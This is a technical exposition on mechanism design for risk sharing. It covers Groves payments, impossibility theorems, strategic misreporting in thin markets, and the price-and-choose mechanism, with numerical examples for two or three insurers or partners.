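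With the true tolerances, A receives 10.87 and B receives 12.65, so A pays B the difference, which is 1.77 when calculated from the unrounded amounts. Each gains 1.05 compared with the equal split, and no money leaves the pair.

With only two possible tolerances, reporting truthfully is best for each party, whichever tolerance the other reports. This does not contradict Holmström's result, which requires a continuous range of possible tolerances. If every tolerance from 10 to 30 were possible, a balanced and efficient mechanism could make truthful reporting best only on average.

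The weaker incentives have two drawbacks. Whoever sets the credits must know the probabilities of the parties' utilities, and if those probabilities are wrong, the parties may have reason to lie. The argument also assumes that a party cares only about its average result over the others' possible reports. A risk-averse party also dislikes the uncertainty those reports create, so the standard mechanism does not in general work for the parties that most need to share risk. Groves payments avoid this problem because telling the truth is best whatever the others report.

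### Voluntary participation

Even with the weaker incentives, an impossibility returns if the parties must also be willing to take part. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a buyer and a seller with one indivisible object, where each privately knows what the object is worth to them and the two ranges of possible values overlap. No mechanism can ensure trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, balance the budget, make honest reporting best for each party on average, and leave both willing to take part.

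Suppose the seller values the object at 40 and the buyer values it at 60. Under Groves payments, the buyer pays 40 and the seller receives 60, so that neither party's report affects their own price. The difficulty is that an outsider has to provide the missing 20.

Requiring truthful reporting to be best only on average does not help. Holmström notes that when the parties' private values are independent, any efficient scheme that meets this weaker requirement must match a Groves scheme on average. Only the fixed charges can then be changed. They could cover the shortfall, but a buyer with a very low value or a seller with a very high one hardly expects to trade and would rather stay out than pay them.

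Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer found an important exception in 1987. When partners own an asset and one of them is to take it over, an efficient mechanism can balance the budget and leave every partner willing to take part if their shares are equal enough. With two partners whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere in the same range, this works as long as neither owns more than about 79 per cent. A seller always wants to overstate the asset's value, but a partner doesn't know whether it will buy or sell, so overstating or understating the value could lose it money.

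Both theorems assume risk-neutral parties, who would have no reason to share risk. The theorems can still apply if certainty equivalents replace the object's values, but the parties must then be neutral towards the uncertainty about each other's reports.

Risk sharing also differs from a sale in that some trade usually benefits both parties. If one risk-averse party owns the whole venture and the other owns none of it, both gain from trading at least a small share at a suitable price. In the example with two possible tolerances, suppose B owns the whole venture and A pays B a fixed 5 on top of the expected-externality transfers. Both parties are then better off in all four combinations of tolerances, so they would take part however much they dislike uncertainty. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, by contrast, depends on doubt about whether any trade is worthwhile. It suggests that voluntary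 and efficient risk sharing may fail, but does not show that it always does.

### Misreporting in small markets

Real parties seldom use Groves payments. A more familiar arrangement combines the efficient sharing rule with market prices, both calculated from the parties' reports. Because parties must pay for their shares, they no longer have the crude incentive to ask for everything. But with few parties, each one's report also affects the price.

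Anthropelos, Kardaras and Vichos (2017), in *Effective risk aversion in thin risk-sharing markets*, studied this case for exponential utility and normally distributed payoffs. Each party knows what the others own, but not how much risk they can tolerate. Each submits its demand for the risky asset at every price, and its risk tolerance determines how strongly that demand responds to the price. A party can therefore misstate its tolerance by submitting a demand that differs from its true one.

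Suppose A and B each own half of a second venture whose payoff is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 40. The paper's formulas then give the following results.

| | Truthful reports | Strategic reports |
|---|---|---|
| A's reported tolerance | 30 | 20 |
| B's reported tolerance | 10 | 12 |
| A's final share | 75% | 62.5% |
| Price of the whole venture | 60 | 50 |
| A's gain from trading | 1.67 | 2.50 |
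| B's gain from trading | 5.00 | 2.50 |

A is buying risk and pretends to be more cautious, which lowers the price. B is selling risk and pretends to be less cautious, which makes B look less eager to sell and keeps the price from falling further. In the equilibrium of the two-party game, the parties end up exactly halfway between their original shares and the efficient ones. Because the cost of risk rises with the square of the share in this model, half of the trade still achieves three quarters of the possible gain.

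A gains from the game and B loses. Anthropelos and colleagues show more generally that a party may prefer the inefficient outcome to the competitive one if it is tolerant enough of risk or starts with enough of the risk. A would therefore have little reason to support a reform that made both parties report truthfully.

Parties can also misreport the risks they already carry, which matters more for insurers with complicated portfolios than for two owners of one venture. In Anthropelos (2012), *The Effect of Market Power on Risk-Sharing*, each party reports its exposure and the efficient rule is applied to the reports. A party with a fraction λ of the group's risk tolerance does best to report

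(its own exposure)/(1 + λ) + λ²/(1 − λ²) × (the others' reported exposure).

If B is an insurer with a quarter of their combined risk tolerance and A has the other three quarters, B should report 80 per cent of its own risks and claim to hold 7 per cent of A's. A should report 57 per cent of its own and claim to hold 129 per cent of B's. By claiming to be already exposed to B's risks, A can demand a higher premium for taking on more of them.

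If the other parties report truthfully, such a report raises a party's gain from trading by λ²/(1 − λ²), which is 7 per cent for B and 129 per cent for A. A would find it hard to make its claim if B could inspect A's accounts. Anthropelos also gives an example in which parties can choose only how much of their own risk to report, and the more tolerant party's advantage is no longer guaranteed.

The distortion shrinks as the group grows. When n equally tolerant parties trade a given set of securities, the volume of trade falls by a fraction 1/n. This is half for two parties and 8 per cent for twelve, the number of clubs in the shipowners' pool.

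Anthropelos and Kardaras (2014), in *Equilibrium in risk-sharing games*, let the parties misreport probabilities. This also covers misreported exposures, because a party with exponential utility that already holds a risk trades as if it held no risk but thought the states in which that risk does badly were more likely. Each party's best strategy is to understate the probability of the states in which the contract pays it most, because this lowers the price of its claims in those states.

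In the oil bet from the previous section, A put the chance of a high price at 67 per cent and B at 33 per cent. Under the equilibrium conditions of Anthropelos and Kardaras, A reports about 54 per cent and B about 37 per cent, and they make a bet roughly half the efficient size. Compared with truthful reports at market prices, A's gain rises from 0.43 to 0.77 and B's falls from 1.33 to 0.54. Critics of betting on differences of opinion might welcome the smaller bet.

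The same behaviour is more worrying for insurance. When a party chooses its best report, its net payment to the others is always smaller than their combined risk tolerance. In equilibrium, A would therefore never pay B more than 10 net of the premium, however large B's loss. Under the efficient rule, A would bear three quarters of every further unit of B's loss. Strategic reporting therefore limits cover most severely for catastrophes, which are the losses insurers most need to share.

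### When a party hides how risky it is

A different problem for Groves payments arises when a party knows more than its partners about the risk it brings to the group. The proof assumed that each party knows its own value for every division. If only B knows how likely B's losses are, A cannot work out its own value for a division that gives it a share of them. Pram and Schipper cite a 2001 theorem by Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu showing that parties generally cannot reach efficient decisions when one party's value depends on another's private information.

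Bourlès and Henriet (2012), in *Risk-sharing Contracts with Asymmetric Information*, worked out the best contract for a simple case. Two parties with the same risk-averse utility each face an independent chance of a fixed loss. Each party's chance is either low or high, and only that party knows which. An outsider who knows neither party's chance proposes the contract that maximises the sum of expected utilities, provided both parties are willing to sign it and to report their chances truthfully.

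Suppose both parties have exponential utility with a risk tolerance of 10, and each could lose 20. If they share losses equally, a party receives 10 when only it has a loss and pays 10 when only its partner does. Receiving the 10 raises its utility e, or about 2.72, times as much as paying the 10 lowers it. A party will therefore accept equal sharing as long as its partner is at most 2.72 times as likely as it is to be the only one with a loss.

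| Low risk | High risk | What the low-risk party knows | How much likelier its partner is to be the only one with a loss | Accepts equal sharing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | Partner is high-risk | 3.86 times | No |
| 10% | 30% | Partner is equally likely to be either | 2.25 times | Yes |
| 10% | 50% | Partner is equally likely to be either | 3.86 times | No |

The first two rows show that hidden information helps the parties share risk. The low-risk party agrees to share equally because its partner might also be low-risk. Equal sharing also gives nobody a reason to lie, since the contract doesn't depend on the reports.

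In the last row, the low-risk party wants better terms, but if the contract offered them freely, a high-risk party would claim to be low-risk to get them. The contract has to deter this claim. When both parties report low risk and only one suffers a loss, that party receives less than half of their combined wealth. A high-risk party is more likely to suffer the loss, so it expects to lose more from this penalty.

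This breaks the mutuality principle, under which each party's payoff depends only on the total. The two parties may exchange money even when both suffer a loss or neither does. For a wide class of HARA utilities, which includes exponential and logarithmic utility, the contract between a low-risk and a high-risk party requires the high-risk party to pay the other if neither suffers a loss, and the low-risk party to pay if both do. The low-risk party accepts this because it rarely suffers a loss.

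Bourlès and Henriet find that only low-risk parties lose from the hidden information. High-risk parties still share equally with each other. Two low-risk parties would also prefer to share equally, but each must keep part of its own risk to show that it is not high-risk.

Shipowners' clubs pay part of each claim themselves, which may have a similar effect because it makes the pool less attractive to a club that knows its ships are riskier than they look.

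## Posting prices in turn: the price-and-choose mechanism

Direct mechanisms rely on reports, but A and B may already know each other's attitudes to risk, as long-time business partners often do. A mechanism can use this knowledge without requiring anyone to report it.

Echenique and Núñez (2025), in *Price and Choose*, propose one with two steps:

1. The first party posts a price schedule, which attaches a price to every option on the menu. Prices can be negative, but they must add up to zero.
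2. The second party picks an option and pays the first party its price. If the price is negative, the first party pays.

One example is a divorcing couple who must settle custody of their son. They know each other's preferences well, but the arbitrator does not. The mechanism's name recalls "divide and choose", in which one person cuts a cake and the other picks a piece.

The mechanism assumes complete information, meaning that each party knows the other's utility and knows that the other knows. The designer needs to know only the menu. Every payment goes from one party to the other, so the budget balances even if someone makes a mistake. The prices must add up to zero because the second party has to choose an option, and the first could otherwise set every price as high as it liked.

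Earlier theory gave two parties little they could use. Echenique and Núñez note that without transfers, dictatorship is the only Pareto efficient rule that a mechanism can implement between two parties. In 1988, John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed that games with transfers can implement any rule if utilities are cash invariant, but they admitted that their mechanisms were "far from simple".

### Pricing three divisions of the venture

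Suppose the menu consists of the three divisions in the first section's table, and A posts the prices. The figures are again illustrative. B values the divisions at 6.86, 6.14 and 0, an average of 4.34. A sets the price of each division at B's value for it minus this average.

| Division (A's share first) | B's value | Price B pays A | B ends with | A ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 6.86 | 2.53 | 4.34 | 18.13 |
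| 75/25 | 6.14 | 1.81 | 4.34 | 20.23 |
| 100/0 | 0 | −4.34 | 4.34 | 15.41 |

B ends with 4.34 whichever division it picks. In equilibrium B picks 75/25, the efficient division, and A gets 20.23. B owes the 1.81 even if the venture fails, so B must have some money from elsewhere.

B does much worse here than with an equal split, mostly because A moves first. The parties can correct this, for instance by bidding for the first move.

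### Why B picks the efficient division

Echenique and Núñez's proof works for any finite menu. U_A(a) and U_B(a) are the parties' certainty equivalents at option a, and p(a) is the option's price. Cash invariance, which economists call *quasi-linearity* in this setting, means that A ends with U_A(a) + p(a) and B with U_B(a) − p(a).

Exactly one schedule makes B indifferent between all the options. If B ends with the same amount c at each of k options, then U_B(a) − p(a) = c for every a. Adding up the k equations removes the prices, because they sum to zero, and leaves kc equal to the sum of B's values. So c must be B's average value, Avg_B, and the indifference prices are

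p*(a) = U_B(a) − Avg_B.

A can improve on any other schedule. Suppose A posts 2, 1 and −3 instead. B would end with 4.86, 5.14 or 3, so B would pick 75/25 and pay 1. But A could charge 1.10 for 75/25 and lower the price of 100/0 to −3.10. B would still pick 75/25, and A would gain another 0.10.

A similar change works whenever B finds some option strictly worse than the one it picks. A can raise the price of B's pick slightly, raise the price of any option tied with it by twice as much, and cut the price of the worse option so that the prices still sum to zero. If the changes are small enough, B still makes the same choice but pays more. In equilibrium, A must therefore post the indifference prices.

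B is indifferent between the divisions at those prices, but not every choice B could make is consistent with equilibrium. Suppose B planned to pick 50/50, which would leave A with 18.13. A could then lower the price of 75/25 by 0.01 and raise the price of 50/50 by 0.01. B would now strictly prefer 75/25, and A would get 20.22. So the indifference prices are not A's best reply to B's plan, and the plan cannot be part of an equilibrium. A has no best reply to the plan, because however small the price cut, a smaller one would be better.

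In equilibrium, B must therefore pick the option that is best for A at the indifference prices. A then ends with

U_A(a) + p*(a) = U_A(a) + U_B(a) − Avg_B,

which is largest when the sum of the two valuations is largest. With cash-invariant utilities, that option is the efficient one.

More than one option can be efficient. Suppose the menu also included a fourth division, in which A takes 75 per cent and pays B a fixed 1. Its total is 24.57, the same as the 75/25 split without the payment. B's average value over the four options is 5.04, and A ends with 19.53 whichever of the two efficient options B picks, so B may plan to pick either.

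A cannot do better with other prices. Allowed prices sum to zero, so the average amount B would end with across the menu is always 5.04. B's favourite option leaves it with at least this average, so A can get at most 24.57 − 5.04 = 19.53.

The mechanism therefore achieves *full implementation*: every equilibrium gives an efficient option, and each efficient option is the outcome of some equilibrium. This is consistent with Holmström's result on dominant strategies, because A has no dominant strategy here. A's best prices depend on B's utility, which A has to know.

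### Three parties or more

With more parties, each one except the last sees all the earlier price schedules and then posts one for the next party. The last party picks an option for everyone. Each party then pays its predecessor the price that predecessor posted for it.

Suppose C, whose risk tolerance is 40, joins the venture. A posts prices for B, B posts prices for C, and C picks one of three divisions.

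| Division (A/B/C) | Sum of valuations | Price B pays A | Price C pays B | A ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75/25/0 | 24.57 | −11.45 | −14.07 | 6.98 |
| 37.5/12.5/50 | 35.30 | 4.47 | 3.58 | 17.71 |
| 0/0/100 | 24.57 | 6.98 | 10.50 | 6.98 |

We can find these prices by working backward from the end of the game. Once A has posted its prices, B and C play the two-party game, except that B's value for each option is reduced by what B would owe A. B sets prices that make C indifferent among the options, and C picks the one that maximizes B's value plus C's value minus A's price.

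A can therefore treat B and C as a single chooser whose value for each option is the sum of B's and C's values. A sets prices that make this combined chooser indifferent between the options, so the final choice has the largest total value for all three parties. In the table, B ends with 3.52 and C with 14.07 in every row, and C picks the middle row.

The same step works for any number of parties. If the parties after party i behave like a single chooser, party i plays the two-party game with that chooser, so the chain that includes party i also behaves like a single chooser. The price that party i posts for an option is the sum of all later parties' values for it, minus the average of that sum over the menu. Every party but the first ends with its own average value over the menu, and the first gets the rest.

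*Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division* (Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues, 2026) studies a variant in which later parties may reject prices posted earlier. This changes how the gain is divided, but the choice remains efficient.

### Menus with infinitely many divisions

A menu of three options is too short for most risk sharing. If the menu left out the 75/25 split, the parties could do no better than the best remaining option. Even a simple percentage split can take infinitely many values, and a syndicate can also make its shares depend on circumstances. For example, one insurer's share of a hurricane loss might fall when building materials become scarce.

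Ogaku therefore extends price and choose to an infinite menu. The menu contains every division in which nobody profits from the loss, including those whose shares depend on background events as well as the size of the loss. Earlier proofs, such as the one by Jouini and colleagues, could ignore background events because they assumed that a party cares only about the probabilities of its own payoffs.

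If a menu is infinite, B may have no best option, just as there is no largest number below 1. A continuous function always reaches a maximum on a *compact* set, which is roughly a set where every infinite sequence keeps returning close to one of the set's members. Whether a menu is compact depends on how we define "close".

Suppose A and B toss a coin to decide who bears the whole of a loss of 100, and they can use any one of infinitely many coins. Each coin gives a different division, and when a loss occurs, any two of these divisions have a one-half chance of assigning it to different parties. If two divisions count as close only when they give similar payoffs in every state, no subsequence of these divisions converges, so the menu is not compact.

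In the *weak-star topology*, by contrast, two divisions are close if each party's average payoff is nearly the same under a given set of ways to weight the states. Any fixed weighting is almost unrelated to the later coins, so the sequence approaches an equal split. Ogaku proves that the full menu is compact in this topology, partly because nobody can bear more than the whole loss. The menu could also allow side bets and still be compact, as long as no party's position exceeded a fixed multiple of the loss.

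But compactness only helps if the parties' valuations are continuous, so that close divisions have close values. A risk-averse party that cares only about the probabilities of its payoffs dislikes every coin in the sequence equally and prefers the equal split, so its valuation jumps at the limit. A and B have exponential utility, so their valuations are not continuous on the full menu.

*Do law-invariant linear functionals collapse to the mean?* (2021) describes weak continuity as a rather restrictive assumption. A linear valuation that depends only on the probabilities of the payoffs can be weakly continuous only if the average payoff determines it.

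For parties like A and B, Ogaku restricts the menu to fixed percentages. The menu is then compact under the ordinary notion of closeness, and exponential utility is continuous on it. A and B lose nothing by this restriction, because their best possible division, 75/25, is itself a fixed percentage split.

### Prices that average zero

When the menu has infinitely many divisions, their prices cannot simply be added up, so Ogaku requires them to average zero under an *averaging measure*, which spreads a total weight of one over the menu and gives every region some weight. For a finite menu with equal weights, this is the original rule that prices add up to zero.

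Because every region has some weight, A can still post only one schedule in equilibrium. A continuous function whose average equals its maximum must be constant, so B ends with more than its average unless B is indifferent everywhere.

If A and B use a menu of all percentages, weighted evenly, B's average value is 6.11, so the price of 75/25 is only 0.03 and A gets 18.46. The averaging measure affects how the parties divide the gain, but not the risk.

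The schedule must also be continuous, so A can no longer change the price of one division alone to make sure that B picks it. Ogaku instead tilts the whole schedule a little:

p_ε(a) = p*(a) − ε(W(a) − W̄).

Here W(a) is the sum of the parties' valuations at division a, W̄ is the average of that sum over the menu, and ε is a small positive number. The adjustment averages zero, so the rules allow it. B now ends with

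Avg_B + ε(W(a) − W̄),

so B wants the division with the largest sum.

With the three-option menu and an ε of 0.1, the prices become 2.51, 1.58 and −4.08. B would end with 4.36, 4.57 or 4.08, so it picks 75/25, and A gets 20.00. With an ε of 0.01, A gets 20.21.

A can get as close to 20.23 as it likes by tilting the prices less and less, no matter what B does when indifferent. A cannot get more, because B always keeps at least its average. So A gets exactly 20.23 in every equilibrium, which is possible only if B picks a division with the largest sum.

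Leader-follower models often assume that an indifferent follower does what the leader wants. Ogaku points out that proving an equilibrium exists under this assumption doesn't rule out inefficient equilibria in which the follower breaks ties differently. The tilted schedule rules them out without assuming how the follower breaks ties. The argument for more parties is then the same as on a finite menu.

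### Sharing a catastrophe among three insurers

Ogaku applies the theorem to a syndicate of three members who share the part of a catastrophe risk that outside markets would not take. The members judge each division by a common set of stress scenarios, such as a jump in rebuilding costs or a second disaster following the first. Each member values a payoff with the exponential smooth ambiguity formula from the section on disagreement, with the average payoff in each scenario in place of CEⱼ and the scenario's probability as its weight. Here θ is the member's tolerance for differences between scenarios. Divisions that are close in the weak-star sense have similar averages, so this valuation is continuous on the full menu.

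The inequality used to prove 75/25 best for A and B also shows that the members should share the loss in proportion to their tolerances. Suppose the average loss is 10, 40 or 100 in three scenarios with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The table gives the sure cost that each member considers equivalent to its share, with totals calculated before rounding.

| Member's tolerance | Cost of an equal third | Efficient share | Cost of efficient share |
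|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.05 | 1/2 | 16.72 |
| 10 | 15.13 | 1/6 | 5.57 |
| 20 | 11.15 | 1/3 | 11.15 |
| Total | 36.32 | 1 | 33.44 |

The first member sets the price of each division at the other two members' combined valuation of it, minus the average of that combined valuation over the menu. The second member sets prices the same way, using only the third member's valuation. The third member is then indifferent among the divisions and, in equilibrium, picks the proportional one.

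The valuation in this example is weak because, within a scenario, a member cares only about its average loss. It considers a one in a hundred chance of losing 1,000 no worse than a certain loss of 10, whereas an insurer that could go bankrupt would consider it much worse. Exponential utility applied to the losses themselves would reflect this better, but it requires a narrower menu.

### Members with different sets of priors

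The members may also disagree about the probabilities. In Ogaku's most general theorem, each member has its own set of candidate probabilities and its own weights on them, which the smooth ambiguity formula combines into one valuation. The theorem requires each set to contain its own limits. If an event has zero probability under a common reference probability, all the members must also treat it as impossible, so that they agree on which divisions are available.

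For each candidate probability, the member's valuation must be concave and cash-invariant, and it must never fall when the payoff rises. It must also be jointly continuous in the division and the candidate. Ogaku proves that the combined valuation is then continuous on the menu, and that price and choose fully implements the divisions with the largest sum. If the members use different scenarios, however, sharing in proportion to tolerance is no longer efficient in general.

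The members must know each other's candidate probabilities, weights and attitudes to risk, though they can disagree about hurricanes. This is a demanding requirement for competing insurers with private catastrophe models.

The mechanism also takes the parties' beliefs as given. In the earlier example where A was more optimistic about the venture than B, B would pick the division that gives A 85.4 per cent if it were on the menu. Anyone who rejects bets based on differences of opinion would reject this outcome too.

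### When a payment changes the attitude to risk

The proofs so far assume cash invariance. Echenique and Núñez also consider *additively separable* utility, in which a party values option a and a payment m at

uᵢ(a) + ηᵢ(m).

The function ηᵢ can be any continuous, increasing function without an upper or lower limit. The proof shows that every equilibrium outcome of price and choose is still Pareto efficient, but it does not establish full implementation.

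In a 2022 draft, Echenique and Núñez claimed full implementation for two parties with such utilities. In their proof, they ignored transfers when judging which options were efficient. By that standard, all three divisions on A and B's menu are efficient, but B picks only 75/25 in equilibrium, so the claim was too strong.

Separable utility does not cover most risk sharing. A party that maximises the expected utility of its final wealth adds the payment m to its risky payoff y before applying its utility function u, so its value is E[u(y + m)]. If u is logarithmic, receiving money makes the party less averse to the risk it holds. Echenique and Núñez do not treat this case. The argument below extends their proof to it, but the result is not a published theorem.

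Suppose that for every option and every certainty equivalent c, some price would leave B with c. To raise c, A must lower the price of every option, so the sum of the prices falls steadily as c rises and equals zero at exactly one value of c. There is therefore still only one indifference schedule.

A can still improve on any other schedule, because that argument requires only that both parties want more money and that small price changes have small effects. For the same reason, B must still pick the option that A likes best at the indifference prices.

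This choice is efficient among the options on the menu when payments are certain. If the parties switched to another option, B could pay A at most that option's posted price without becoming worse off. A likes B's choice at least as much as the other option at that price, so the switch cannot help one party without hurting the other. The argument extends to more parties because each price schedule makes the next party indifferent, given the prices that party will receive from those after it.

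The outcome is therefore still efficient, but the rest of the menu matters more without cash invariance. Suppose A and B both have logarithmic utility, no other wealth, and a venture that pays 100 or 400 with equal chance. The certainty equivalent of an even chance of L or H is then √(L × H).

| Division (A's share first) | Price B pays A | B ends with | B's certainty equivalent | A ends with | A's certainty equivalent |
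|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | −40 | 40 or 40 | 40 | 60 or 360 | 147 |
| 80/20 | 0 | 20 or 80 | 40 | 80 or 320 | 160 |
| 50/50 | 40 | 10 or 160 | 40 | 90 or 240 | 147 |

B picks 80/20 and pays nothing. If 80/20 were not available, the other two prices would stay the same, and A would get 147 from either option. That wastes 13, since an 80/20 split would give A 160 and leave B as well off. Parties with logarithmic utility share risk efficiently only through fixed percentages, so adding any sure payment to a percentage makes the division inefficient.

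With exponential utility, the menu needs only one efficient division, because sure payments can adjust who gets more without affecting the risk. With logarithmic utility, the menu needs an efficient division for every level at which B might end up, and a menu of all percentages includes them. At the indifference prices, the split that gives B exactly its equilibrium level has a price of zero, and B picks it.

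Adding an option that nobody picks can also change which option is chosen. Suppose the menu in the table also included 0/100, which gives B the whole venture. B's certainty equivalent would rise to 73.5. A would then do best with 50/50 at a price of 20, which is worth 124.1 to A, compared with 121.3 from 80/20, so B would pick 50/50 instead of 80/20. With cash-invariant utilities, the extra option would change the payments but not the choice, unless it had a larger total than the others.

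Full implementation fails for a related reason. An 80/20 split and a 50/50 split without payments are both efficient for these parties. But on the original menu, only the 80/20 split gives B the utility level that the indifference prices allow, so the 50/50 split is never an equilibrium outcome.

The argument can also fail if the parties cannot always compensate each other with money. If B's only wealth is a share of a venture that may pay nothing, B cannot promise A any sure payment, so A may be unable to make B indifferent. For two parties who cannot use money at all, *Compromise by "multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) proposes a procedure in which the parties offer each other sets of options instead of prices.

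## How posted prices divide the gain

Price and choose leads A and B to the 75/25 split, but it divides the 24.57 that this split is worth to them very unevenly. With the three-division menu, A posts the prices and ends with 20.23, while B gets 4.34, its average value over the menu. If B posted the prices instead, A would get its own average of 17.92 and B would get 6.65. (The figures for A and B are again illustrative.)

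Moving first is therefore worth 2.31 to either party. This is the amount by which the best total exceeds the sum of the parties' averages:

η = W_max − (Avg₁ + … + Avgₙ).

In a group of any size, the whole of η goes to the first party.

### The menu sets the benchmark

A posts the prices for every menu in this table, and B always picks the 75/25 split. B's payoff still depends on the options B doesn't pick, because it is an average over the menu.

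| Menu | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50, 75/25 and 100/0 | 20.23 | 4.34 |
| The same, plus 0/100 | 19.59 | 4.98 |
| The same three, plus 95/5 | 20.77 | 3.80 |
| The same three, plus 100/0 with B also paying A 100 | 46.32 | −21.75 |
| All percentages, weighted evenly | 18.46 | 6.11 |

Adding 0/100 helps B because A must charge a high price for an option that B likes so much. The prices add up to zero, so the other prices have to fall, and 75/25 goes from 1.81 to 1.16. Adding an option that B dislikes has the opposite effect. The fourth menu shows that A could take an unlimited amount if A wrote the menu and could include side payments.

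Ogaku's menu excludes side payments, which rules out that last trick, but the choice of averaging measure can still change B's payoff a great deal. On the menu of all percentages, B's average payoff could be almost anything between 0 and 6.93, depending on whether most of the weight is on divisions that give B little or a lot. Ogaku calls the measure a transparent design parameter and has the parties commit to the menu and the procedure in advance. Parties who understood the mechanism would then bargain over the menu and the weights before committing.

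The parties might not commit if they already own something. Suppose A and B each own half of the venture, so that B has 6.86 without an agreement. On the three-division menu, B would lose 2.53 if A posted the prices and 0.22 if B posted them. A party is guaranteed to do at least as well as it would without an agreement only if its average over the menu is at least what it already has.

### Prices with a different sum

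The simplest correction is to change the sum of the prices. Lowering every price by the same amount doesn't affect which option the chooser prefers, so the outcome stays efficient and only the payment changes. Echenique and Núñez show that if the prices of k options must add up to α, the chooser ends with its average value for those options minus α/k. A sum of −7.59 would leave B with 6.86 on the three-division menu.

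An arbitrator who doesn't know B's utility can't work out that figure, but the parties can set the sum themselves if A names it (α) and B then decides whether to post the prices or to choose. If the sum is zero, B would rather post, which gives B 6.65, than choose, which gives B 4.34. A does best to name the sum that makes B's two roles equally good, just as someone cutting a cake does best to cut it evenly when the other person picks first. That sum is −3.46, which leaves A with 19.08 and B with 5.49 in either role.

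### Bidding for the first move

An auction leads to the same payoffs. All parties submit bids at once, the highest bidder moves first, and the others share the winning bid equally. Moving first is worth η to any party, so a winner who pays b gains η − b, while each of the others gains b/(n − 1). These are equal when

b = (n − 1)η/n.

With two parties, the bid is half of η, or 1.15. If A wins, it ends with 20.23 − 1.15 = 19.08 and B ends with 4.34 + 1.15 = 5.49. If B wins, the final payoffs are the same.

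Ogaku gives a short argument that no equilibrium can produce anything else. By bidding this b, a party secures a gain of at least η/n. If it wins, it keeps η − b, which equals η/n. If it loses, the winning bid was at least b, so its share of that bid is at least η/n. Since every party can secure η/n and there is only η to share, each must get exactly η/n.

The parties could also draw lots for the first move, which would give them the same payoffs on average. But they dislike risk, and a draw adds some that bidding avoids. Because B wouldn't know whether it would end with 6.65 or 4.34, the procedure would be worth 5.42 to B instead of 5.49. The loss is small here, but it would grow with the square of η.

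Echenique and Núñez present bidding as a way to reduce inequality, but here it does so only compared with A moving first. If B would otherwise have moved first, the auction lowers B's payoff from 6.65 to 5.49 and widens the gap. The auction guarantees that the parties' payoffs differ by exactly as much as their averages do, whoever wins.

### Letting the chooser reject the prices

Funaki and colleagues change the rules in their *price, accept and choose* mechanism, which lets the second party reject the posted prices and pick any option on the menu without paying. B's favourite option is the equal split, so B can now be sure of 6.86 instead of 4.34.

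A can still get B to pick 75/25 by pricing it at −0.72, so A pays B 0.72. The other two options can be priced at 0.36 each. B then ends with 6.86 whether it accepts the prices and picks 75/25 or rejects them and picks the equal split. As in price and choose, A could break this tie with a slightly better offer, so B accepts in equilibrium. A ends with 17.71, well below the 20.23 it gets from price and choose.

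Each party now does better by moving second, ending with 2.04 more when it chooses than when it posts the prices. If B posted them, A could reject them and take the whole venture, worth 19.74, which would leave B with only 4.83.

With more parties, a rejection cancels all the earlier prices, and the game starts again with the rejecting party moving first. Funaki and colleagues prove that every equilibrium is efficient and that each party gets its marginal contribution, the amount by which its presence raises the best total for itself and the parties after it. They also show that the first party never gets more than it would from price and choose.

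The right to reject may be much too strong when the parties share a loss. Suppose A and B owe 0 or 100 with equal chance and the menu contains every percentage split. B could reject A's prices and leave A with the entire loss. To persuade B to bear the efficient share of a quarter, A would have to pay B 18.86, and A would end at −75.43 while B ended at zero. If B posted the prices, the positions would be reversed. An insurer would be unlikely to join a pool on these terms unless it knew that it would be the one to choose. The menu would need to exclude divisions that let a party bear none of the loss, and someone would again have to decide which divisions to exclude.

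### Outside options and price caps

Echenique and Núñez also describe a version that protects what a party already has. The second party may refuse all the options and take an *outside option*, which is what the parties would have without an agreement. The prices also no longer have to add up to a fixed sum. A can then make 75/25 just attractive enough for the second party to accept, and price every other option too high for them to choose.

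If the outside option is the equal split, A pays B 0.72, and the payoffs are 17.71 and 6.86, the same as in price, accept and choose. The match is a coincidence, because B's favourite division on the menu is also the equal split.

| Outside option | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Neither party gets anything | 24.57 | 0 |
| Each keeps half of the venture | 17.71 | 6.86 |
| B keeps the whole venture | 17.64 | 6.93 |

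Neither party can end up below its outside option, because B can always choose the outside option and A can force B to choose it by setting every price too high. Options that nobody picks no longer affect the payoffs. The drawback is that A keeps the entire gain, as it does when it makes a final offer.

If the prices still had to add up to zero, B would get the larger of its outside option and its average. With an outside option worth nothing, B would get 4.34 instead of 0. Echenique and Núñez mention this combination as a way to help parties with weak outside options, but don't give the details.

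A cap on prices also protects the chooser. If no price may exceed τ and prices are otherwise unrestricted, A charges τ for B's favourite option and prices 75/25 so that B is indifferent between the two, which leaves B with 6.86 − τ. An arbitrator who doesn't know anyone's utility can use the cap to guarantee that the chooser ends at most τ below the value of its favourite option. A cap of zero gives the same payoffs as price, accept and choose.

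### Three values from cooperative game theory

Cooperative game theory studies how a group should divide what its members can achieve together. It starts with the worth of every coalition, which is any subgroup, including a single member. Funaki and colleagues connect posted prices to this theory with two sets of coalition worths that differ only in the worths of single parties.

| Coalition | Worth if a lone party picks its best option | Worth if a lone party gets its average |
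|---|---|---|
| A | 19.74 | 17.92 |
| B | 6.86 | 4.34 |
| A and B | 24.57 | 24.57 |

The first set suits a party that can reject the prices and impose its favourite option, while the second suits a party with no influence over the choice.

An *imputation* is a division of the group's worth that gives each member at least what it is worth alone. On the second set of worths, the imputations for A and B run from 17.92 and 6.65 to 20.23 and 4.34. These extremes are the results of price and choose when B moves first and when A does. Halfway between them lies the *centre of the imputation set*, which gives party i

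v(i) + [v(N) − Σⱼ v(j)]/n,

where v(i) is the worth of party i alone and v(N) is the worth of the whole group. For A and B this is 19.08 and 5.49, the result of bidding for the first move. Funaki and colleagues prove that the match holds for any number of parties, and that a random order gives the same payoffs on average.

The *Shapley value* gives each member the average of what it adds to the group when members join one at a time, taken over all possible orders. With the first set of worths, A adds 19.74 if it joins first and 24.57 − 6.86 = 17.71 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 18.72. B's is 5.85. The parties receive these amounts on average under price, accept and choose when the order of moves is random.

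Funaki and colleagues reach them without a draw by using an auction. Each party names the compensation it wants from the other for moving first, and the party that asks for less moves first and receives that amount. In equilibrium, both ask for 1.02.

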